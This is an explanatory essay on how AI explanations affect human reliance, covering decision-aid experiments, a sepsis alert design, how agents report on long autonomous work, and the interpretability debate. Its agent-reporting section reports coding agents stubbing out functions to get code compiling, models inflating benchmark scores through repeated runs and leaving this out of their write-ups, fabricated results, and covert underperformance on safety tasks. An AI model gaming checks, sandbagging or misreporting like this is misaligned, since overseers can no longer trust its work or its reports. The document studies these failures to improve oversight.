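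The tasks were also short. Workers spent about 17 seconds on each beer or book review and finished within 15 minutes, which left little time to build a mental model of the AI. Explanations might help more when someone sees them every day for a year and learns what a bad one looks like. The quiz players did get better at choosing between two agents that disagreed, from 27% right in the early rounds to 75% in the later ones, though they also saw the results. Long use could just as easily make explanations less useful, because people under pressure stop reading text that rarely changes what they do.

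The AI systems in these studies were mostly much weaker than today's. Many explanations consisted of a few highlighted words, and even the recent studies used models that their developers have since replaced. Newer models write more fluently and can argue more convincingly for a wrong answer, so the older experiments probably understate how much an explanation can mislead people, and may also understate how much people can learn from a good one.

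Finally, the effect of a persuasive explanation depends on how often the advice is right, and researchers usually set that rate themselves. When GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases, written reasons raised the tutors' accuracy from 70% to 73%, which was not a statistically significant difference. If GPT-4 had been right on only half the cases and the tutors had accepted its advice as readily, the reasons would have lowered their accuracy from about 57% to 55%. Most sepsis alerts are false, so reasons that made nurses act more readily on every alert would mostly send doctors to patients without sepsis.

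## Which kinds of explanation help people catch an AI's mistakes?

On average, adding an explanation does not reliably change people's decisions, but some designs have helped people catch more of an AI's mistakes. Nearly all of these designs have drawbacks, usually that people take longer to decide or reject good advice along with the bad.

### Making an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out. The person has to trust it or solve the maze, unless the AI also draws the route, which the person can follow to check that it never crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science are also slow to solve but quick to check. Highlighting words in a film review may show what influenced the model's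 output, but the reader still has to read the review to know whether the critic liked the film.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In all five where it did, people and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, including one on sepsis treatment, they did not. In the remaining three, the team beat either alone, but the explanations may have added nothing, because teams without explanations had done so too. The theory was designed to fit these results, so they cannot independently test it. The sorting is also debatable, since written arguments for multiple-choice answers appear in both groups.

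*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test, in five experiments with 731 online participants. People had to pick the right exit from four in each maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually set at 80%. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting had no clear effect on how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Checking a route takes about as much effort as solving a small maze, but much less than solving a large one.

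The form of the explanation also mattered. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right…") worked no better than giving no explanation. When the software turned the route blue after it hit a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

Real explanations are seldom this good. The researchers made sure that the explanation for every wrong answer had a visible flaw, but a real system can give a sensible reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a correct one, which may lead people to reject it. Even in a maze, people who see that a route goes through a wall know that the route fails, but they still don't know which exit is right. And nobody can check a prediction about the future when it is made, such as a prediction that a patient will develop sepsis within four hours.

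Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, an explanation's verifiability matters more than its faithfulness. This is true of the maze, where a valid route proves the answer however the AI found it. It is less true of the sepsis alert whose score rose because of an antibiotic order, since a nurse could verify every symptom the alert listed and still be misled.

To help people catch an AI's mistakes, a display has to simplify the particular comparison that settles the answer, not just reduce mental effort. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people wearing augmented-reality headsets to choose, within 20 seconds, which of four coffee machines in a building would serve them soonest. An "X-ray" view showed the machines and queues through the walls, which was supposed to save people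 the work of relating a flat map to the building. People accepted more of the AI's bad suggestions with the X-ray view than with the map. Their median score was 0.70, compared with 0.88 with the map and 0.75 for the AI alone. They also did worse with the X-ray view when they had no AI, so it probably made distances harder to compare.

### Making people think first

People can also miss a mistake because they never examine the explanation. Doctors sometimes use checklists and pauses, known as cognitive forcing, to interrupt a hasty judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

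When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people agreed with it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing also raised how often they found the right ingredient, from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid less than half of the harm. Accuracy over all the questions was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%), so people must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right.

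Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them a little less, though those differences could be due to chance. The people who most liked and trusted a system tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%.

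### Evidence without a verdict

Forcing designs still give people a recommendation in the end. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which often gives none. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, as evaluative AI would. All but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Prudence.

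The argument draws on research showing that experts tend to start with a few likely options and look for evidence about each. A recommendation can fix their attention on one option, and contrastive explanations do not solve this. A system that explains why it chose sepsis rather than dehydration gives the case for sepsis, but a doctor also needs the case for dehydration.

One way to supply both is to calculate a weight for each finding. To compare sepsis with dehydration, the weight would be

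log [ P(finding | sepsis) / P(finding | dehydration) ]

where each P is how often the finding occurs in patients with that condition. Suppose high lactate occurs in 60% of sepsis patients and 20% of dehydrated ones. The ratio is 3, which favours sepsis. A pulse that is equally fast in both groups has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero. If a normal temperature occurs in 30% of sepsis patients and 90% of dehydrated ones, its ratio is one third, and it exactly cancels the lactate, provided the two findings are otherwise unrelated. A nurse who saw only the "top reasons" for sepsis would not learn this.

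*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a system based on weights of evidence. People using it made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than when the AI gave a recommendation or only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. Another experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), found no improvement in decisions, so the benefit of this approach is still unproven.

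Weighing evidence also takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, fairly important decisions that people have time to think about. It would be a poor choice where the AI is far better at the task than its users, because withholding a diagnosis that is usually right would probably cause more errors than it prevented.

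### Giving people reasons to doubt

Language models usually support their answers with details, whether or not the answers are right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from prepared model answers. Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with details. This fits the argument about verification, since a good source lets the reader check the fact itself.

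People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. This result is less certain because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. These occurred naturally, so the explanations may have been weaker in other ways too. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users, which would help only with mistakes that produce one. Sources also have drawbacks. They made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, and language models sometimes cite sources that are inaccurate or do not exist.

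Disagreement inside a system could also warn people of a mistake. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw a separate verdict from each source. Conflict between the separate verdicts had no effect, although the researchers had expected it to make people more careful. People overrode wrong advice about 46% of the time whether or not they could see the conflict.

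When the AI's opinions based on the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing this did affect people's decisions. It raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80%, but cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25%. People had no good reason to find the agreement reassuring, because the researchers had chosen cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether its parts agreed or not. Both opinions also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors, and people who got feedback might learn to use it. The researchers suggest showing the separate opinions only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

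### Paying people to think

Accepting bad advice can be a sensible choice for someone whose effort goes unrewarded. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the AI's answer when

P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β)

Here P<sub>AI</sub> and P<sub>H</sub> are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and avoiding the effort of solving the problem is worth 1 penny to the person. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept advice that is only 63% likely to be right. A bonus of λ/P<sub>H</sub>, or 1.25 pence, for each problem they solve correctly themselves would raise that threshold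 back to 80%.

The researchers tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved it themselves and the AI was not confident.

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy | Photographs completed |
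|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced automatic acceptance, but the differences in accuracy were tiny. The paper reports them as statistically significant, yet with 60 people in each group, differences this small would normally be well within the range of chance. The targeted bonus looked more useful on photographs that people tend to identify better than the AI does, where accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, though that gain is uncertain for the same reason. The targeted bonus also increased mental strain.

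The bonus on every photograph encouraged people to pretend to work independently. They often chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the answer the AI had already given. This happened 45% of the time, compared with 17% without the bonus, when people presumably just agreed with the AI. A hospital that rewarded nurses for overruling an alert, or for recording that they had thought about it, could get similar results.

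### The best support depends on the task

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks. The AI was right on six out of ten questions in both tasks, and 20 students received each kind of support.

In one task, students worked out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They scored 25% alone and 54% to 61% with the AI's answer, and nothing the researchers added to the answer made a significant difference. Students who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5% of its errors, while those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16%, but the difference could be due to chance. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

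The other task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, and there the language model's explanations were clearly the best support.

| Support on the logic questions | Accuracy | AI's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

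The students who read these explanations also agreed with right answers more often, so they had not simply become more sceptical. Readers can check a written argument against a written question line by line, but to check a description of shapes they have to turn it back into a picture. Probabilities were probably less useful on the logic questions because the model was often very confident when it was wrong.

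These results need to be replicated. The tasks also differed in which AI they used and how good its explanations were, so the type of task may not have caused the difference in results. No group answered the logic questions without AI. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for errors corrected, which suggests a copying mistake. Even with the best support, students missed more than half of the AI's errors.

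Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and used the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities. This calculation was done afterwards on the same students' answers, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

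### A design for the sepsis alert

Nurses cannot verify that a patient will develop sepsis, but they can verify much of what the prediction rests on. The alert should therefore direct them to things they can check at the bedside or in the record. For the man in bed 4, it might show this:

| What to show | Example | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|
| How often such alerts are right | "About 1 in 5 alerts is correct" | Decide how much weight to give it |
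| Two or three findings, with times | Temperature 38.6 at 14:10; lactate raised at 13:40 | Repeat a doubtful reading |
| The strongest evidence against | Vomiting since yesterday, no obvious infection | Consider dehydration |
| Any effect of the staff's own actions | "Without the antibiotic order, there would be no alert" | Discount the alert as a second opinion |
| What the software lacks | "No urine output recorded today" | Ask or measure |

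The software would produce the line about the antibiotic by recalculating the score as if nobody had ordered the drug. This tests the model directly, without relying on a feature attribution. The line about evidence against sepsis would need reliable figures on how often each finding occurs in sepsis and in the conditions that resemble it. If the hospital doesn't have these figures, it should leave that line out.

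Most alerts are false, so the alert should not include a fluent paragraph in favor of a sepsis diagnosis. It also should not describe the vital signs and laboratory results as "agreeing", because that could reassure people without good reason. A long list of attribution scores would take time to read and give the nurse little to check.

A compulsory 30-second wait could delay urgent treatment. Instead, the nurse could confirm one listed finding before replying, or press a button to skip this step and call a doctor if the patient looks seriously ill. Each nurse gets fewer than two alerts a month, so this would add little work. A fourth reply, "a reading looks wrong", should be added to the existing options and sent to the engineers as well. Doctors usually have a little more time, so they could note their own most likely diagnosis before opening the evidence.

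The hospital should first test the design on past cases whose outcomes it knows. It should randomly assign nurses to see the bare alert, the alert with its current "top reasons" or the new display. About four in five of the alerts should be false, as on the ward, and some cases should contain a faulty reading or a score that an antibiotic order had raised. The hospital should judge the results mainly by how many true alerts nurses pass on, how many false ones they set aside and how long they take, not by how satisfied they are.

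Suppose that out of 100 alerts, nurses using the current display forward 18 of the 20 true ones and 48 of the 80 false ones to doctors. If nurses using the new display forwarded only 36 false alerts and still forwarded 18 true ones, doctors would get 12 fewer unnecessary calls. But if they forwarded only 17 true ones, the hospital would have to weigh those 12 calls against one more missed patient. It should set a limit on missed cases before the test, so that nobody can choose the limit to defend a result.

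A trial on the ward could then alternate the displays by week, so that every patient still gets the alert and only the explanation changes. Of about 235 alerts a month, some 47 would be true, and perhaps four or five of those patients would die. That is far too few deaths to detect an effect on mortality in a reasonable time, so the trial should measure time to treatment and follow up the patients whose alerts nurses dismissed. It should also run for at least a year, because in a month or two most nurses would see each display only once or twice, too few times to show whether they keep reading it.

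## What should an AI agent explain after long work on its own?

A sepsis alert concerns one patient, and a nurse can check much of the evidence behind it in a minute or two. An AI agent may work for days and hand over thousands of files, after making more choices than anyone could ask about. It is still reasonable to ask about any one choice, but the person who has to accept the work needs to know what the agent did, why it did it that way, and what to check. Knowing what to check matters most, because there will be time to check only a small part of the work.

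### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, and the agents were copies of its model Claude, up to 64 at a time. Under Sumner's supervision, they took eleven days to turn 535,496 lines of Zig into a Rust version that passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

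The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Suppose an engineer can read 400 lines an hour carefully enough to notice mistakes, though real rates vary widely with the code and the reader.

1,009,272 ÷ 400 ≈ 2,523 hours

The engineer would need about 22 months to read it all, working six hours a day and 230 days a year. Someone who read ten times as fast would still need more than eight weeks. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would have taken the engineer more than three hours to read.

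Sumner read a lot of the code but put more effort into the process that produced it. The work began with three hours of discussion with Claude about how to translate particular patterns, which Claude turned into a written guide. The agents then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume it was wrong. They saw only the change, so the reasoning of the agent that wrote it could not influence them.

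When a fault kept recurring, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage the agents had to get everything to compile, so they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones, among other fixes, and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it.

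Tests did most of the remaining checking. Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they worked unchanged on the new version, and on one platform they made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and then failed. Sumner's team has fixed them all, though Sumner works for the company that makes Claude. Users may find others.

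One of the 19 shows what a report could have added. An agent needed a number that affected how many file names Bun could store. It used 64 as a placeholder and disclosed this in one comment among a million lines, saying that a later phase of the work would supply the real value. That never happened, and the limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some users' projects reached.

### What a useful report contains

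Much of a large piece of work follows from a few decisions, so a report should start with those and the alternatives the agent rejected. Sumner made the two biggest decisions in moving Bun from Zig to Rust. He chose to translate everything at once, because a gradual port would have needed a lot of temporary code. He also kept the Rust close to the original Zig instead of using the usual Rust style, so that the team would still recognise its own program. Naming the rejected option gives readers the kind of contrast Miller describes. It also lets them object to a decision without reading the thousands of lines that follow from it.

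The agent should next list its assumptions and unfinished work, including the stand-in value of 64. But it can list only the assumptions it has noticed. Another regression happened because Zig and Rust have similar-looking commands for checking that something is true. Zig always runs the code inside the command, while Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive. An agent that treated the commands as equivalent would have had no assumption to report. It could still have stated which tests it ran on which version, which might have helped an engineer find the gap.

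The report should also cover failures, including how many times the agent tried before it succeeded. A result that worked on the first try is better evidence than the best of fifty attempts. Describing failed approaches can also keep the next person or agent from repeating them.

An agent should say specifically what it is still unsure of, such as "I could not test this on Windows", because a general warning about possible errors doesn't help anyone find them. In a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who consider a confident wrong number worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

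Finally, each important claim needs a link to the test result, file or log entry that supports it. As the maze experiments suggest, an explanation helps most when it makes an answer easy to check. Human summaries need links too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the number of compiler errors the agents had to fix at about 1,600, while Sumner's own account gives about 16,000. A reader with a link to Sumner's account can check the number in seconds.

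### Logs, summaries and reconstructions

A raw log is the fullest record of an agent's work, but few people can use it directly. The Bun port consists of 6,502 saved changes, or "commits", not counting merges, and 695 of them were made in a single hour. A reader who samples a few dozen may easily miss the one that matters. A log can also look more objective than it is, because the agents describe their own commits, and any reasoning in the log is a chain of thought, which can leave out the actual reason for a choice.

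A summary by the agent solves the problem of length, but the agent chooses what to leave out, and the result can mislead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which their organisation, Epoch AI, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better method for training language models, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Both models' write-ups implied that they had succeeded, but Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

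The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of ten runs will then average about 51.5, although the method has not improved. The logs showed that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them.

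Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, although these had little effect. They barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods. Owen and Bye note that none of this was directly untrue, and they cannot tell whether the models meant to deceive, were confused or were incoherent. Whatever the reason, a summary made of true sentences can still give readers a false picture.

That was one task with a few models, but OpenAI has found related problems in its own systems. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, the company acknowledges cases of fabricated research results (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). It later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done during a task (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). The GPT-6.2 models, which it did release, were more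 likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on coding tasks framed as safety research, without reporting it. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on those tasks, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research (thezvi, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

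Alternatively, somebody else can reconstruct the work from the files and records, without relying on the agent's account. DARPA's AI Forge programme has made this one of its research challenges. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz, an outsider, reconstructed the Bun port from its public history and counted 276 merges. Sumner gives 6,778 commits with merges and 6,502 without, a difference that matches kiriz's count.

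The reasons for an agent's actions are harder to reconstruct than the actions themselves. In kiriz's account, the agent went through three strategies for checking that the code compiled, each in response to the scale of the work. In Sumner's account, a person directed much of this, including the decision to fix compiler errors one component at a time. The public history records the changes but not the conversations that led to them, so someone reconstructing the work from it can get the sequence right but credit the wrong party with the decision.

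These sources are more useful in combination. A reviewer could pick 20 claims at random from an agent's summary and look for the evidence in the log. If one claim in ten is misleading, and the reviewer recognises a misleading claim on checking it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%

But this cannot reveal an omission, and Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs. To catch that, the reviewer has to pick stretches of the log at random and check whether the summary gives a fair account of them.

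Little research exists yet on how people review agents' work. In one 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both authors clearly rejected the work. Among other faults, the agents had a poor sense of what was worth publishing, handled dead ends badly and drifted from their instructions. These reviewers had already worked on the same questions, an advantage that someone who delegates a task to save time will not have. No controlled experiment seems yet to have given people a log, a summary or a reconstruction of the same work, with known faults in it, and counted how many they found. The advice above therefore rests on a few cases and on experiments with much shorter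 tasks.

### A proof that is correct but not understood

In mathematics, a computer can check an agent's result completely, so we can see what people still want from an explanation once they know the result is right. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If it holds, prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

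Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day later. Several independently written checkers accepted it. One took about 3 minutes and another about 28, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

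The checkers establish that the steps prove the statement written in the file, but people still had to check that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they confirmed that the statement matched the definition already in Mathlib and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

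Before computer checking, understanding a proof and knowing whether it was right usually went together. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of another famous problem, the abc conjecture, in more than 500 pages that almost nobody could follow. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) recounts that two mathematicians later found what one of them called an unfixable gap, and that Mochizuki replied that they had not understood the work. His colleagues could not agree on whether the proof was right because they did not understand it, whereas Lean made it possible to agree about Alpöge's proof in a day.

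One person reading 400 lines an hour would take about 31 years to read the 17 million lines. Claude also wrote a description in ordinary mathematical language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. One team has since compressed the Lean version to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). That would take about 32 days to read at the same rate, though proofs are probably slower to read than ordinary code.

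A shorter proof is still not an explanation, because Lean code shows which step follows from which but not which few steps contain the main idea or why anyone would have thought of trying them. Mathematicians want to know why this approach worked when the others, the foil in Miller's sense, had failed for 167 years. They also want to know whether its ideas would help with other problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that one reason to prize such a problem is that a solution would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. James Maynard of Oxford thinks it is too early to tell how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

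What mathematicians have learned so far is mostly that the hypothesis is true, along with a generalised version that the proof also covers. That is valuable in itself, because large parts of number theory depended on the generalised version. For the ideas, they have mainly Alpöge's four-page note, long extracts of which appear in thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The note traces the argument back to Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting in 1969. Methods of Stepanov's kind rest on a fact about polynomials. If a polynomial of degree D is zero at N points, and m times over at each of them, then

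N·m ≤ D

so a larger m, the "multiplicity", puts a tighter limit on the number of points. Showing that something is zero several times over involves derivatives, and whole numbers do not have derivatives. Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates some multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over the numbers up to X it should have √X links, or 1,000 links for the numbers up to a million.

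A few sentences like these give a specialist a better sense of why the argument might work than the Lean code does. But Alpöge admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and warns that his account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He took that account from a machine-written summary. Lean has checked the proof but not the summary, so the best available explanation of the result is still uncertain.

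Better explanations of the proof are on the way. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft to help colleagues follow the methods. Alpöge intends to write up the argument properly and expects others to simplify it greatly. Jonathan Keating of Oxford compares the proof with OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, in which researchers found many familiar ideas. At first glance, he thinks the new proof has "completely different ingredients". Working out what they are could take months or years.

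### Asking authors to explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, now requires human authors to show that they understand their results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their work, which matters because a conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

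Each paper submitted to the 2027 conference must therefore come with a 20- to 30-minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and explain the problem, the results, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame its difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers need not watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If the video is late, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.

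The rule is a sensible way to find authors who cannot explain their work at all. It works less well against someone who rehearses a script written by a language model, because a viewer can't interrupt a recording to ask why a step is necessary. A short live conversation would be a better test, and closer to Miller's view of explanation as an exchange, but it would be harder to arrange. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions. If the committee's 99 members shared 1,600 videos and watched each one once, that would already take about seven hours per member. The committee calls its new policies experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the rule works.

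### Checking, steering and learning

STOC wants explanations mainly so that others can learn, whereas Epoch AI's researchers needed to check a result and Sumner often needed to steer work in progress. Machine verification can replace an explanation only when the purpose is checking, and only to the extent that someone can state exactly what a correct result would be. The Riemann hypothesis already had such a statement. Nobody has a complete statement of what Bun should do, so its tests covered only part of it and 19 regressions got through. Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve, but the score could not show how many runs they had needed to reach it.

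To steer an agent, a supervisor needs to know its reasons while there is still time to act on them. When Bun's agents replaced functions with empty ones, more of the program compiled, so the falling error count would have looked like progress. Sumner had to find out how the agents were reducing the errors before he could stop them. Such an explanation can be brief, but it must be faithful, because a plausible but false account of good progress would lead the supervisor to leave the agents alone.

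Verification helps least when the purpose of an explanation is learning, but a student who gets stuck on a step of Alpöge's proof can still be confident that the step is sound. An explanation for learning also doesn't have to follow Claude's route. If somebody finds a 50-page proof that uses the same central idea, or a better one, mathematicians will learn more from it than from a faithful record of how Claude arrived at 17 million lines. They would need that record only to learn how Claude finds its ideas.

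## Should explanation research come before other ways of making AI reliable?

Bun's tests and the Lean checkers gave people good reason to rely on work that nobody had read in full. These cases raise the question of why explanation research should get money and researchers ahead of such methods. Hardly anyone wants it to replace testing, but people disagree about which work is most urgent and whether a system should have to be explainable before anyone uses it for something important.

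### The case for putting explanation first

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that many worries about AI arise because nobody fully understands how language models work. Developers therefore discover "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give out dangerous information, only when somebody tries them. They cannot put firm limits on a model's mistakes, which keeps it out of some financial and safety-critical work. They also cannot tell whether a model is inclined to deceive people just by questioning it, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers.

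Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set itself the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. In an early exercise, one team hid a fault in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, some of them using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, though the tools may not have been essential. The short timeline makes interpretability research urgent, but it also supports work on any other safety method that could be ready sooner.

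The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a similar case, addressed to the US government. It adds some near-term uses, such as correcting an outdated fact in a model or removing a secret that the model has memorised. Existing methods can do both but tend to damage the model's other abilities, and better knowledge of how a network stores facts might prevent that. The federation accepts that a safety strategy also needs thorough tests and ways to control AI systems.

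### The argument for public money

The federation wants Congress to fund interpretability research through grants, prizes and tax credits. It relies on the principle behind the federal research plans, which is that public money should go to work that companies neglect.

Explanation fits that description in some ways. A hospital can compare the price and accuracy of two sepsis alerts, but it cannot easily tell whether their explanations are faithful or only plausible, so it has little reason to pay more for faithful ones. A supplier may lose sales if its explanations expose faults. Auditors and patients would benefit from faithful explanations, but they do not buy the software.

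Companies do have reasons to study their own models. They need to find faults, and Amodei hopes interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations. He advises competitors who don't want that to invest more themselves. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2025, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Public money would therefore probably add most in independent audits and in explanations for people outside the company, because companies gain least from these.

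Outside researchers still need access to the models. The federation's second proposal is research agreements in which agencies contribute knowledge of security threats, companies and research groups contribute expertise, and the partners look for weaknesses together and try to repair them. Amodei notes that many basic questions suit universities because they need little computing power.

The third proposal is for agencies to prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, by counting the risks of an opaque system as part of its cost. Agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, which the federation admits is currently difficult. Without a sound ranking, a supplier could win the preference with a persuasive demonstration.

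### The case against

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, gives the examples of aspirin and lithium. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully explained. London thinks that medicine is right to accept such treatments when careful studies show that they work, and that hospitals should judge AI the same way.

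The comparison with aspirin is weaker for AI systems that change. An aspirin tablet made next year will do what this year's did, but a supplier can change a model's behavior overnight with an update. A nurse also has to decide whether each alert is mistaken, which a doctor doesn't have to do with each tablet.

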